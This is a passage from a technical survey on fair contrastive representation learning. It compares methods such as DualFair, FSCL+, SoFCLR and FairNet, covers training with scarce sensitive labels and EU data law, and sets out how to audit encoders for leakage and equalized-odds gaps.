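| Adult | 0.91 / 19.3 / 8.1 | 0.83 / 8.8 / 14.9 | 0.80 / 2.9 / 6.4 |
| German Credit | 0.76 / 6.5 / 17.7 | 0.67 / 2.1 / 11.4 | 0.73 / 0.6 / 14.5 |
| COMPAS | 0.74 / 11.8 / 8.7 | 0.72 / 5.0 / 7.9 | 0.72 / 4.0 / 4.1 |
| LSAC | 0.85 / 4.6 / 4.9 | 0.80 / 7.4 / 26.5 | 0.78 / 5.3 / 3.6 |

DualFair has a smaller parity gap than conditional InfoNCE on all four datasets. But on LSAC, both methods have a larger parity gap than logistic regression on the original rows. On COMPAS with race as the sensitive attribute, DualFair's counterfactual gap is 31.1 points, compared with 6.1 for the original rows.

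On Adult, most of DualFair's fairness comes from giving the groups the same distribution. Without the counterfactual positives, the parity gap rises from 3 to 4 points and the counterfactual gap from 6 to 8. Removing the SWD term as well raises the parity gap to 12 points. Even with both, a classifier could predict sex from DualFair's vectors with an AUROC of 0.61.

### What the counterfactuals assume

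DualFair assumes that each row is determined by $s$ and other causes $u$ that are independent of $s$. It also assumes that the generator has found the right $u$, which data alone cannot establish. For example, one generator could match the tallest woman with the tallest man and the shortest woman with the shortest man, while another could match the tallest woman with the shortest man. Both can rebuild every row perfectly with a $u$ that is independent of sex, and both recover the original row when sex is switched and then switched back, but they produce different counterfactuals for almost everyone.

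The generator also cannot separate the effects of sex from correlations in the sample. In an example from Adult, changing a person's sex also changed their age and family relationship. "Wife" has to become "husband", but sex does not determine age. Changing only the sex column is not a safe alternative, because the other columns still reveal sex. When *FairContrast* tried such copies on Adult, most of the parity gap remained.

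To check the generated rows, Han and colleagues trained a classifier on them alone and tested it on real rows. On Adult, its AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.91 after training on real rows. The generated rows therefore preserve most of the relation between a person's features and income. The test can't show whether any particular counterfactual is right, so the counterfactual gap, which depends on generated pairs, is also uncertain.

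### What later tasks lose

A feature that a later task needs may be strongly correlated with $s$. Suppose 95% of women and 5% of men in a set of photographs wear make-up. In a mixed batch with equal numbers of each sex, encoding make-up can lower a contrastive loss by up to 0.69 nats. In a batch of only one sex, it can lower the loss by at most 0.20 nats, because nearly all the negatives match the anchor on make-up. The encoder may then encode make-up poorly, even if a later user wants to recognise it.

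Attractiveness in CelebA is a much milder case. The label's entropy is 0.69 nats in a mixed batch and 0.61 within one sex, which may be why label-free FSCL loses so little accuracy. The loss is larger with sex and age combined. Those two attributes alone predict the attractiveness label correctly for 72% of the training set, while SparseFARE's accuracy on the test set is 70.4%.

Tsai and colleagues warn that removing a variable can hurt tasks that depend on it. In their speech encoder, the same conditioning slightly improved phoneme recognition but lowered speaker recognition by 22 points. Without target labels, training cannot distinguish a harmful shortcut from a useful feature.

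Training without target labels also cannot directly enforce equalized odds, which requires comparing sensitive groups within each target label. DualFair's SWD term instead encourages demographic parity, which, if fully achieved, forces errors on any later task where base rates differ between groups. Conditional InfoNCE enforces neither criterion. On Adult, it lowered the estimated information about sex within each income label only from 0.10 to 0.08.

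On CelebA, FSCL is both fairer and more accurate than its label-free version, so an owner who has labels for one main task will usually do better with FSCL. If the tasks are unknown, each later user has to measure the EO gap on their own task. Impossibility results for unknown tasks suggest that a better loss will not make this check unnecessary.

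## Training when few or no samples carry sensitive labels

Most of the methods so far need to know every training sample's sensitive group, even when they don't need target labels. Nielsen and Nguyen's FARE, for example, computes its attention weights from the sensitive attributes of all samples in the batch. Data owners often lack this information because labelling is slow and expensive, some people decline to state their ethnicity, and privacy law restricts what an organisation may record.

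### What EU law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so the ordinary data protection rules apply to them.

Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems process special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A provider may do this only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. It must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed them. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The European Commission had proposed extending this permission to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk, so a company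 should check the amended text before it collects labels on this basis.

The 2024 conditions suit FSCL, which uses the sensitive labels only in training. They are harder to meet with a classifier that takes each new person's ethnicity as input. Guessing ethnicity with a model probably doesn't avoid the law, because the guesses are also sensitive data about identifiable people.

### FSCL+ with some of the labels

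Park and colleagues removed the sex labels from part of CelebA's training set and tried two ways of using the unlabelled photographs. The first applies FSCL+ to the labelled photographs and SupCon to the rest. The second trains a sex classifier on the labelled photographs, uses it to pseudo-label the rest, and applies FSCL+ to all of them. Every photograph keeps its label for attractiveness, the target. Each cell gives the EO gap and then the accuracy.

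| Photographs with a sex label | SupCon on the rest | Pseudo-labels for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6.5 / 79.1 | |
| Half | 13.4 / 79.3 | 12.8 / 79.4 |
| A quarter | 18.7 / 80.0 | 13.4 / 79.5 |
| A tenth | 20.7 / 80.2 | 16.5 / 79.6 |
| A twentieth | 23.4 / 80.6 | 18.8 / 78.5 |
| None | 30.5 / 80.5 | |

Without pseudo-labels, labelling half the photographs gives about 71% of the reduction in the gap that labelling all of them gives. The gap is 30.5 points with no labels, 13.4 with half and 6.5 with all. One encoder processes all the photographs, so what it learns from the labelled ones carries over to the others.

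Pseudo-labels make little difference when half the photographs have real labels, since the improvement of 0.6 points is smaller than the variation between runs. They matter much more when labels are scarce. A twentieth of the labels with pseudo-labelling gives about the same gap as a quarter without it, which saves about four fifths of the labelling. However, pseudo-labels lower accuracy by 2.1 points there. Park and colleagues also point out that FSCL+ with a twentieth of the labels does better than SupCon with an adversary and all the labels, which has a gap of 21.0, but this is true only with pseudo-labels.

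### How wrong pseudo-labels create wrong pairs

FSCL discourages encoding sex because an anchor's negatives all have its own sex. A wrong pseudo-label puts people of the other sex among them. Let $q$ be the share of an anchor's positives that really have the other sex, and $m$ the same share of its negatives. Start from an encoder that is blind to sex, and let it add a small $\delta$ to the cosine of same-sex pairs and subtract $\delta$ from mixed pairs. The average similarity of the positives changes by $(1-2q)\delta$ and that of the negatives by $(1-2m)\delta$, so the loss rises by

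$$2(q-m)\,\frac{\delta}{\tau}$$

With correct labels $m$ is zero, which gives the earlier penalty of $2q\delta/\tau$. If $m$ exceeds $q$, the loss rewards encoding sex.

Suppose a dataset has 400 women and 100 men with $y=1$, and 100 women and 400 men with $y=0$. The next table compares three sets of pseudo-labels, each 90% accurate overall. The last column gives the average penalty in units of $\delta/\tau$.

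| Wrong pseudo-labels | Negatives of the wrong sex | Penalty for encoding sex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.64 |
| 50% in the two small data groups | 11% | 0.42 |
| 10% in every data group | 32% | 0.00 |
| 12.5% in the two large data groups | 33% | −0.03 |

Errors in the large groups distort the average most. If 10% of the 400 men and 10% of the 100 women with $y=0$ are mislabelled, 40 men join the 90 correctly labelled women, and 31% of the negatives for a correctly labelled woman with $y=1$ are men. Only 10 women join the group labelled as men.

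Errors in the small groups mostly harm those groups. In the second row, half of the 100 men with $y=1$ are mislabelled as women. All the negatives for these 50 men are women, so encoding sex lowers their loss. FSCL+ was meant to give men with $y=1$ extra weight, but the 50 mislabelled men share a quarter of the total weight with 400 women, while the 50 correctly labelled men share another quarter among themselves. Each mislabelled man therefore has a ninth of the weight of a correctly labelled one. This pattern of errors is likely in practice, because a classifier trained on skewed data can use attractiveness as a cue that someone is a woman, and will then be wrong most often about attractive men.

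Park and colleagues do not report the accuracy of their pseudo-labels. If half of CelebA had pseudo-labels that were wrong 5% of the time in every data group, the penalty would shrink by only about a sixth. The gap nearly doubled, from 6.5 to 12.8, so a few evenly spread errors are probably not the whole explanation. Errors concentrated in the small groups, which FSCL+ weights heavily, could be one cause. A practitioner can check for this by measuring the pseudo-labels' error rate in each data group on held-out labelled samples. A single overall accuracy would not distinguish the rows of the table.

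### Edited photographs as positives

FairCL, a 2023 method by Zhang, Kuang and colleagues, uses a limited number of sensitive labels to generate positives. According to *Provable Optimization for Adversarial Fair Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (Qi, Lin and colleagues, 2024), an image editor changes the sensitive attribute in the anchor's photograph, and the edited version becomes the positive. The negatives are views of other photographs that share the anchor's original sensitive attribute. Training the encoder requires no target labels.

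This restores the penalty that label-free FSCL lacks. An edited positive always differs in sex from its anchor, so $q$ is 1 instead of 0, and encoding sex raises the loss by $2\delta/\tau$.

The result depends on the editor. If the editor leaves a woman recognisable as a woman, the positive still has the anchor's sex and the penalty disappears. If it changes her apparent sex but also removes her make-up and shortens her hair, the encoder learns to ignore make-up and hair length, which a later task may need. DualFair's counterfactual rows have the same weakness. When sensitive labels are scarce, the editor also has few examples from which to learn the difference between sex and the features correlated with it.

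### An adversary that uses only the labelled photographs

Qi and colleagues avoid the editor and return to adversarial training. Their method, SoFCLR, applies a SimCLR-type loss to every photograph and an adversary only to those with a sensitive label:

$$\min_F\;\max_a\;\; L_{\text{con}}(F) \;+\; \alpha\; \underset{\text{labelled } x}{\text{mean}}\; \log a_s(F(x))$$

Here $a_s(F(x))$ is the probability that the adversary $a$ assigns to the correct sensitive group, and $\alpha$ is the weight on fairness. The contrastive loss never uses $s$, so unlabelled photographs need no pseudo-labels and cannot form wrong pairs.

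SoFCLR's contrastive loss compares each image with the whole dataset instead of one batch. A batch gives only a rough estimate of the loss's denominator, and dividing by that estimate biases the gradient. For example, if the true denominator is 5 and two small batches give estimates of 1 and 9, the estimates average to 5, but their reciprocals average to 0.56 instead of 0.2. SoFCLR therefore keeps a running average of the denominator for each image, so it does not need large batches.

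Qi and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches a stationary point, where small changes to the encoder no longer improve the objective, but they do not establish how fair the encoder is at that point. They also show that an ideal encoder trained against an ideal adversary makes the vectors independent of $s$, which implies demographic parity. This result leaves out the contrastive loss, and an encoder that gives every image the same vector would also achieve independence. With the contrastive loss included, fairness depends on $\alpha$ and on the strength of the adversary.

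In the experiments, 5% of the training photographs have a sensitive label, or about 8,100 in CelebA. The most comparable baseline is a version of SimCLR that adds conditional contrastive learning on the same 5%, since neither encoder uses target labels. The table shows results for attractiveness and sex.

| Method | Sensitive labels in training | Accuracy | Equalized odds gap | Demographic parity gap |
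|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | None | 80.1 | 26.6 | 45.0 |
| SimCLR with the conditional loss | 5% | 79.9 | 22.2 | 39.6 |
| SoFCLR | 5% | 80.0 | 14.9 | 36.5 |

SoFCLR uses scarce sensitive labels better than the conditional loss does, though its advantage is smaller on UTK Face, where only 500 photographs had such labels. There, SoFCLR reduced the equalized odds gap from 16.8 to 15.4 for age and from 15.9 to 13.0 for ethnicity. A SoFCLR encoder trained on CelebA kept part of the benefit when tested on UTK Face, with a gap of 4.5 for age, compared with 5.8 for the conditional loss and 6.9 for SimCLR.

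The adversary is still far from the ideal one in the theory. The parity gap of 36.5 points is only slightly below the difference of about 40 points between how often women and men are labeled attractive, which means much of the label's information about sex must remain.

The true label budget is also larger than 5%, because Qi and colleagues chose each method's settings on a validation set with all target and sensitive labels. This set holds 10% of CelebA, about 20,000 photographs. Someone with only 8,100 labels would have to tune $\alpha$ on a small part of them.

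SoFCLR's gap of 14.9 is not directly comparable with the 18.8 of FSCL+ with a twentieth of the sensitive labels, because FSCL+ trained its encoder on every target label and the two papers split the data differently. Even plain SimCLR has an accuracy of 80.1% in one paper and 75.7% in the other. The SoFCLR paper's comparison with ordinary supervised fairness methods is also poorly matched, because those methods trained only on the labelled 5%.

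### Reweighting by the worst validation losses

When there are no sensitive labels, a common approach is to improve results for whoever the model serves worst. *Self-Supervised Fair Representation Learning without Demographics* (Chai and Wang, 2022) applies this approach to contrastive learning. Its training set has neither target nor sensitive labels, but a separate validation set has target labels.

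The method has two levels. The lower level trains the encoder, with parameters $\theta$, on a weighted sum of the contrastive losses $L_i$ of the training samples. The upper level chooses the weights $v_i$ and the parameters $\omega$ of a linear classifier to minimise the average of the $k$ largest classification losses $\ell_j$ in the validation set:

$$\theta^*(v) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i v_i L_i(\theta), \qquad \min_{v \ge 0,\;\omega}\; \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \ell_j\big(\theta^*(v), \omega\big)$$

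An exact solution would require training the encoder again for every choice of weights. Chai and Wang use an approximation. They first train the encoder on the validation set with a supervised contrastive loss, then repeat these steps:

1. Take a batch of training samples, make two views of each, and compute every view's contrastive loss.
2. Freeze the encoder, retrain the linear classifier on the validation set, and find the $k$ largest losses.
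3. For each view, take the dot product of two gradients with respect to the encoder's parameters: that of its contrastive loss and that of the average of the $k$ losses.
4. Set negative products to zero, scale the others so that the weights average 1, and update the encoder with these weights.

A positive product means that a small training step on a view would also lower the worst validation losses. If four views have products of 3, 1, 0 and −2, their weights are 3, 1, 0 and 0. A step on the last view would raise those losses, so the encoder does not train on it in this step.

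The next table gives the equalized odds gap. TAC is a fairness method that uses target labels and one sensitive attribute for every training sample. Chai and Wang ran it once with the attribute they used to measure fairness and once with a different one, such as race when they measured fairness by sex.

| Task | Sensitive attribute | Plain contrastive | Chai and Wang | TAC, right attribute | TAC, other attribute |
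|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Sex | 20.6 | 13.3 | 5.0 | 16.7 |
| COMPAS | Race | 38.3 | 24.4 | 4.7 | 29.7 |
| Adult | Sex | 22.8 | 17.6 | 8.2 | 21.4 |
| Adult | Race | 22.3 | 16.5 | 9.1 | 20.7 |
| CelebA, attractive | Sex | 20.6 | 16.2 | 10.2 | 19.6 |
| CelebA, sex | Age | 14.4 | 10.8 | 5.3 | 12.3 |

Reweighting narrows the gap in all six rows and lowers accuracy by at most 1.5 points. It narrows the gap less than half as much as TAC does when TAC is trained with labels for the attribute being evaluated. But TAC trained with another attribute does worse than reweighting every time, so someone who has labels for sex cannot assume that a method using them will also make the classifier fair by race. Adversarially reweighted learning, an earlier method that also needs no sensitive labels, comes within a point of Chai and Wang's reweighting on three of the rows. With only three runs, it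 is uncertain which of the two is better on those rows.

Chai and Wang's method needs target labels for a validation set. They describe this set as small, but it contains 16% of the data, or about 32,000 photographs in CelebA. An owner with that many target labels could also consider labelling a few hundred of those photographs for sex.

### Groups that the worst losses miss

The $k$ largest losses may not come from a sensitive group. Suppose the validation set has 1,000 people, and the classifier is wrong for 40% of a group of 50 and 12% of the other 950. It makes 20 errors in the small group and 114 outside it. If all errors have similar losses and $k$ is 100, only about 15 of the 100 largest losses come from the small group, and the other 85 determine most of the gradient. A group with no members in the validation set has no influence on the gradient.

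The method can also miss groups that suffer different kinds of error. If 20 women wrongly receive a negative prediction and 20 men wrongly receive a positive one, the samples with the largest losses may include equal numbers of women and men. The method then doesn't push the encoder towards equalized odds, even though the errors deny opportunities to women and give them to men.

A good classifier has a large loss on a sample with the wrong target label, so the encoder may also give weight to training samples that help it reproduce labelling errors. Chai and Wang leave robustness to a noisy validation set for future work. Their convergence theorem does not help with any of these cases, because it concerns the validation loss and does not involve groups.

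### Correcting selected samples

Reweighting changes the encoder for every sample, whereas *FairNet* (Zhou, Liu and Jiang, 2025) corrects only samples that seem to belong to a minority group. The paper presents one design for use with complete, partial or no sensitive labels.

FairNet uses a small network, the detector, to estimate the probability that a sample belongs to the minority from the vectors at an intermediate layer. If this probability exceeds a threshold, FairNet switches on a correction module, which changes a layer's weight matrix from $W$ to $W + BA$. This technique, known as low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds few parameters because the matrices $B$ and $A$ are narrow. The modules and detector together add 0.2 million parameters to the image model's 29.6 million.

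The correction module trains on a triplet loss, a contrastive loss with one positive and one negative:

$$L = \max\big(D(z_a, z_p) - D(z_a, z_n) + \text{margin},\; 0\big)$$

The anchor $z_a$ is the vector of a minority sample, and $D$ is the distance. In the implementation, $z_p$ is the average vector of majority samples with the anchor's target label, and $z_n$ is the average vector for another target label. Both averages come from the original model and stay fixed. If the anchor is 0.9 from $z_p$ and 1.0 from $z_n$, a margin of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.4. If the distance to $z_n$ stays at 1.0, the loss reaches zero when the distance to $z_p$ falls to 0.5. FairNet moves only the minority sample and pulls it only towards the majority average, whereas FSCL also pulls an anchor towards people from its own sensitive group.

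Zhou and colleagues argue that this improves fairness without lowering overall accuracy. For a minority share $p$, they derive the condition

$$\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}} \;\ge\; \frac{1-p}{p} \cdot \frac{\text{accuracy lost by the majority if corrected}}{\text{accuracy gained by the minority if corrected}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the shares of the minority and of the majority that the detector flags. On CelebA, $p$ is 0.15 and a typical detector flags 94.1% of the minority and 3.45% of the majority, a ratio of 27. Overall accuracy then holds up as long as the correction costs the majority less than 4.8 times what it gains for the minority. Without a detector the ratio is 1, and the correction may cost the majority at most 0.18 times the gain.

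The condition has to be measured, so it can't provide a guarantee in advance. The derivation also assumes that the correction affects the flagged members of each group in the same way as the rest of their group. The majority samples that a detector flags by mistake are probably the ones most like the minority, so the correction may affect them differently.

### FairNet's claims for full, partial and absent labels

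The table shows results on CelebA. The target is sex, and the "sensitive attribute" is blond hair.

| Method | Attribute known in training | Attribute known for new samples | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | EO gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | No | 95.8 | 77.9 | 10.6 |
| FairNet, no labels | No | No | 95.8 | 82.3 | 7.3 |
| FairNet, partial labels | For some | No | 95.9 | 86.5 | 5.6 |
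| Group DRO | Yes | No | 94.0 | 87.4 | 4.7 |
| FairNet, full labels | Yes | Yes | 95.9 | 88.2 | 3.8 |

FairNet with full labels has the best figures, but it needs each new sample's true sensitive attribute in place of the detector. Group DRO and FairNet with partial labels don't need this information after training. Of these two, group DRO has the smaller fairness gap, while FairNet is 1.9 points more accurate.

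The evidence for FairNet's claim about partial labels is good. In a separate experiment, labelling 163 photographs, or 0.1% of the training set, cut the EO gap from 10.2 to 7.3 points. Labelling 1% cut it to 6.5, and labelling the rest lowered it only to 5.9. These numbers do not agree with the paper's main results, which give a smaller gap of 5.6 with only partial labels. FairNet also tolerates errors in the detector's training labels. With 40% label noise, the gap rose only from 5.8 to 6.9 points, though with completely random labels the model was about as unfair as before correction. The test added noise only to the detector's labels, so it does not show what happens when wrong labels enter the triplet loss.

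FairNet's method for training without sensitive labels depends on the strong assumption that minority samples are outliers. It uses a detector to flag samples in sparsely populated parts of the vector space, then treats them as the minority. On CelebA, where the minority was blond people, the detector flagged 74.2% of the minority and 7.7% of the majority, so by our calculation about 63% of the flagged samples belonged to the minority. Blond people make up 15% of the data and may well look like outliers. But women make up 58% of CelebA's training set, so there is no reason to expect an outlier detector to flag them, even if the classifier makes many errors about them.

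Zhou and colleagues define the groups by the sensitive attribute alone, but their worst-group figures don't fit that definition. In the version with full labels, worst-group accuracy rose by 10.3 points and overall accuracy rose by 0.1. If the worst group were all blond people, overall accuracy would have risen by about 1.5 points. The worst group must be much smaller, probably blond men.

Hair colour tests whether a model relies on a misleading correlation and reveals little about discrimination. The same is true of the paper's second dataset, where the attribute is whether a sentence contains a negation. The third dataset, on hate speech, is more relevant to discrimination. With BERT, a module for posts about African Americans cut the EO gap for race from 20.1 to 11.2 points. A second module, for posts about women, cut the gap for sex from 12.6 to 8.2, and accuracy stayed within 0.2 points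 of its original 79.8%. With the smaller DistilBERT, the first module lowered the gap for race only from 26.5 to 24.4. The second lowered the EO gap for sex but raised the demographic parity gap from 7.6 to 12.9. These experiments used partial labels, so there is no comparable test of FairNet's label-free version on groups of people.

### Searching for poorly served clusters

An encoder's owner can still look for unequal treatment after training, even without sensitive labels. Rahman and Ogbuokiri (2026) do this in *Uncovering Latent Subgroups* for CLIP's vectors of chest X-rays from CheXpert. They connect the X-rays in a graph according to how similar their vectors are, then divide the graph by spectral clustering, which finds groups that are strongly connected internally and weakly connected to each other.

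The method also suggests how many clusters to use, based on the eigenvalues of the Laplacian, a matrix derived from the graph. A graph in three separate pieces has exactly three eigenvalues of zero, and weak links between the pieces make two of them slightly larger. If the smallest eigenvalues are 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.61 and 0.70, the large jump after the third suggests three clusters. The auditor can then compare a classifier's performance across the clusters.

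Rahman and Ogbuokiri found stable clusters with noticeable differences in performance that an audit by demographic group had missed. Auditing by cluster can therefore reveal problems that nobody thought to label. But like the subgroups that Maritn and Ogbuokiri infer for sampling, the clusters need not be demographic groups, and a difference between scanners needs a different remedy from a difference between ethnic groups. Clustering can also overlook a sensitive group. If older women are spread evenly over the clusters, every cluster can have the same error rate even though the classifier performs poorly on older women in all of them.

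When there are many clusters, some can also have high error rates by chance. With 20 clusters of 100 patients and a true error rate of 10% in each, the worst cluster will typically have an observed error rate of about 16%. An auditor should therefore use half of the patients to find the worst clusters and the other half to measure those clusters' error rates, then label a sample from each cluster whose error rate is still high to find out who is in it.

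## Testing the representation and the predictions separately

Leakage and error rates measure different kinds of fairness, so an auditor has to test the encoder's output and the classifier separately.

### The audit procedure

The steps are the same for any encoder, contrastive or not.

1. Freeze the encoder and compute $h$, the vector that the classifier will receive, for every sample.
2. For the probes, use people whom the encoder did not see in training. Divide them into training, validation and test sets, with all of one person's samples in the same set.
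3. Train a linear probe and several kinds of non-linear probe to predict $s$ from $h$. Do this once for everyone and once within each target label.
4. Train the task classifier on $h$, then measure the true and false positive rates of each sensitive group.
5. Repeat everything, including the encoder's training, with at least three random seeds, and report the average and the spread.
6. If the method has a setting that trades accuracy for fairness, repeat the audit at several values and plot accuracy against the EO gap.

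In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) use a similar design. They reserve 10% of each tabular dataset for training five probes (a logistic regression, a gradient-boosted tree and three neural networks) and report the highest score.

The probes must be trained from scratch even if the encoder was trained against an adversary. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a tweet encoder against an adversary that predicted the author's race, using labels inferred from dialect and location. The adversary's final accuracy was 49%, no better than guessing. But when they froze the encoder and trained a new network with the same architecture on the same tweets, its accuracy was 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets that the encoder had never seen. One likely reason is that the encoder keeps changing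 during training, so the adversary is always fitted to an earlier version.

If the same person appears in both the training and test sets, a probe can learn to recognise the person instead of the attribute. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) therefore keeps each user in only one set. Training another probe to predict $y$, as *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does, helps check that the method has removed $s$ rather than damaged the whole vector.

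No single kind of probe is always the strongest. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), a nearest-neighbour probe recovered the erased attribute 57.3% of the time on one tweet dataset, compared with 52.9% for a four-layer neural network. On another tweet dataset, the neural network did better, with 64.1% against 62.4%. That 64.1% is almost no leakage, because always guessing the larger group is right 63.1% of the time. With balanced accuracy or AUROC, the score from guessing between two groups doesn't depend on their sizes and is 50% or 0.5 respectively.

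A probe can also score near chance because the test set is too small. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, treat this as a question of statistical power. With 50 women and 50 men, the AUROC of a probe that has learned nothing still varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.058. For an 80% chance of detecting leakage at the 5% level, the probe's true AUROC must be about 0.64. With 1,000 people, a true AUROC of 0.55 is enough. Hai and Li recommend calling a null result from a small sample "underpowered" instead of "unbiased".

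The error rates are also uncertain, and running more seeds does not fix this because every seed uses the same test set. If the set has only 50 men with $y=1$, a true positive rate of 80% has a standard error of 5.7 points. An auditor can estimate this uncertainty by resampling the test set with replacement at least 1,000 times, as Parikh and colleagues do.

### How to read the results

| Result | What it shows | What it leaves open |
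|---|---|---|
| A linear probe scores at chance | A linear classifier finds little of $s$ in $h$ | A non-linear probe may recover $s$ |
| Every probe scores at chance | These probes find little of $s$ in this sample | A stronger probe may recover $s$ |
| A probe scores above chance overall | $h$ contains information about $s$ | The target label may account for all of it |
| A probe scores above chance within a label | $h$ contains information about $s$ beyond the label | The classifier may not use it |
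| The EO gap is small | This classifier has similar error rates for each group on this test set | Another classifier, threshold or population may have a large gap |
| The EO gap is large | The error rates differ between groups | The cause may be the encoder, the classifier, the labels or a small sample |

*Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) makes the same point about the second row: probe accuracy cannot guarantee that a stronger attacker would fail.

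The task classifier's predictions can also reveal $s$, so they can be used to check the probes. Suppose the examples with $y=1$ include equal numbers of women and men, and the women receive a positive prediction 30 percentage points more often. Guessing "woman" for every positive prediction and "man" for every negative one is then right for 65% of these examples. In general, the leakage within a label is at least 50% plus half the gap in positive prediction rates, so a probe that scores lower than this is too weak.

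### Two encoders and four data groups

Suppose a test set has 100 people in each of four data groups. Encoder A outputs one number, either 0 or 1. Encoder B outputs two numbers. The first is 0 or 1, and the second records the person's sex. In both cases, the classifier uses the first number as its prediction. The table gives the number of people in each group who receive a 1.

| | Encoder A | Encoder B |
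|---|---|---|
| Women with $y=1$ | 90 | 80 |
| Women with $y=0$ | 10 | 20 |
| Men with $y=1$ | 60 | 80 |
| Men with $y=0$ | 40 | 20 |
| Leakage overall | 50% | 100% |
| Leakage within each label | 65% | 100% |
| EO gap | 30 points | 0 points |

Encoder A outputs 1 for half the women and half the men, so its output contains no information about sex and the classifier satisfies demographic parity. But the classifier is right for 90% of women and only 60% of men. With Encoder B, the classifier has equal error rates for women and men, even though the encoder's output reveals everyone's sex.

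Elazar and Goldberg claim to prove that zero leakage guarantees equalized odds when the four data groups are the same size. Encoder A is a counterexample. They correctly show that the true and false positive rates have the same sum in both groups (90 + 10 and 60 + 40 for encoder A), but then wrongly conclude that each rate is also the same.

Encoder B is fair only because the classifier ignores the second number. A classifier trained on these data would have no reason to use it, because sex doesn't help predict $y$ once the first number is known. This changes if the base rates differ. If only 10% of men had $y=1$, just 31% of the men whose first number is 1 would have $y=1$. The most accurate classifier would then predict 0 for every man, so the true positive rate would be 0% for men and 80% for women.

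Perfect independence between the representation and the sensitive attribute overall guarantees only demographic parity. Independence within each target label guarantees equalized odds, as long as the same threshold applies to everybody. If the base rates are equal, independence within each label also implies independence overall, so both criteria hold. Encoder A shows that independence overall does not imply independence within each label.

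Parikh and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They used normalizing flows, a non-contrastive method that makes the groups' distributions match, to train models for each kind of independence. The table shows their results on Dutch, a tabular dataset, after they removed half the positive examples from the group with the lower base rate. Leakage and performance are AUROCs, and the gaps are in percentage points.

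| Aim of training | Leakage overall | Leakage within labels | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.77 | 0.77 | 30 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Independence overall | 0.52 | 0.79 | 1 | 31 | 0.71 |
| Independence within labels | 0.68 | 0.56 | 27 | 3 | 0.89 |

The second model hides the group almost completely, but its equalized odds gap is six times that of ordinary training. The first model has nearly the same leakage within labels as the second, but a gap of only 5 points. Leakage within labels therefore allows a large gap but doesn't always produce one.

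Aiming for overall independence widened the equalized odds gap on four of the five tabular datasets. It narrowed the gap on the fifth, COMPAS, and on both chest X-ray tasks, in one case from 10 to 5 points. None of the models reached exact independence, and partly removing group information can reduce a model's reliance on the group without forcing error rates to differ between groups.

### The 2022 study of leakage and error gaps

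In their 2022 paper, Shen and colleagues asked whether methods with low leakage also have small error gaps. They reused the tweet and profession tasks from the 2021 paper, with dialect and sex as the sensitive attributes. The tweet data have 100,000 training and 8,000 test samples, and the biographies used for the profession task have 257,000 and 99,000.

The eight methods intervene at different points:

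- Cross-entropy applies no correction.
- INLP and a system with three adversaries remove $s$ from the representation.
- FairBatch changes how often each data group appears in training, and EOGLB changes how much each sample counts in the loss. Neither tries to remove $s$.
- Gate openly gives the model each person's dialect or sex and uses balanced training to stop it from learning misleading correlations.
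- The parity and opportunity forms of the reversed contrastive loss mix the sensitive groups, either across the whole batch or within each label.

Each cell in the next table gives the accuracy, the true-positive-rate gap and the leakage to a non-linear probe, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Tweets | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 72.3 / 38.8 / 87.9 | 82.3 / 14.9 / 98.0 |
| INLP | 73.3 / 14.4 / 86.7 | 82.3 / 11.4 / 97.6 |
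| Adversaries | 75.6 / 9.6 / 78.8 | 81.9 / 9.4 / 88.6 |
| FairBatch | 75.1 / 9.4 / 88.4 | 82.2 / 10.5 / 98.0 |
| EOGLB | 75.2 / 9.9 / 85.7 | 81.7 / 11.6 / 97.2 |
| Gate | 76.2 / 9.9 / 100.0 | 83.7 / 9.6 / 100.0 |
| Contrastive, parity form | 75.8 / 11.9 / 54.2 | 82.1 / 15.7 / 76.3 |
| Contrastive, opportunity form | 74.1 / 15.9 / 80.1 | 81.8 / 14.8 / 84.9 |

On tweets, the parity form has by far the lowest leakage, but four methods have smaller gaps, including Gate, which reveals the dialect completely. On biographies, the two contrastive forms have the lowest leakage and about the same gaps as cross-entropy. Every other correction narrows the gap by at least 3 points but leaks more than the contrastive forms.

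Shen and colleagues calculated the correlation between low leakage and small gaps by sorting the methods into five families, fitting normal distributions to the results of the runs, and drawing 20,000 random points for each family. The correlation was 0.072 on tweets and −0.222 on biographies. They concluded that the two kinds of fairness have little or no linear relation.

The 100,000 simulated points make this result look more precise than it is, because they all come from 40 runs of eight methods. The eight averages in the table have correlations of 0.10 and −0.58. If the methods were a random sample, a correlation of 0.10 would be compatible with a true value from about −0.65 to 0.75. The individual counterexamples are stronger evidence. Gate shows that a small gap doesn't require low leakage, and the contrastive forms on biographies show that lower leakage doesn't necessarily narrow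 the gap.

The two measures also correspond to different kinds of independence, since the probes predict $s$ across all samples, while the gap compares people with the same label. For the parity form on tweets, the gap of about 11.9 points is a root mean square over the two sentiments, so at least one sentiment must have a gap at least that large. The leakage within that sentiment is therefore at least 56%, more than the probe's overall 54.2%. Probes within each label might have tracked the gaps more closely, but the paper doesn't report any.

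To test whether reducing leakage further with one method would narrow its gap, an auditor can change only that method's fairness weight and measure leakage and the gap at each setting. A comparison of different methods cannot establish this.

### What linear probes miss

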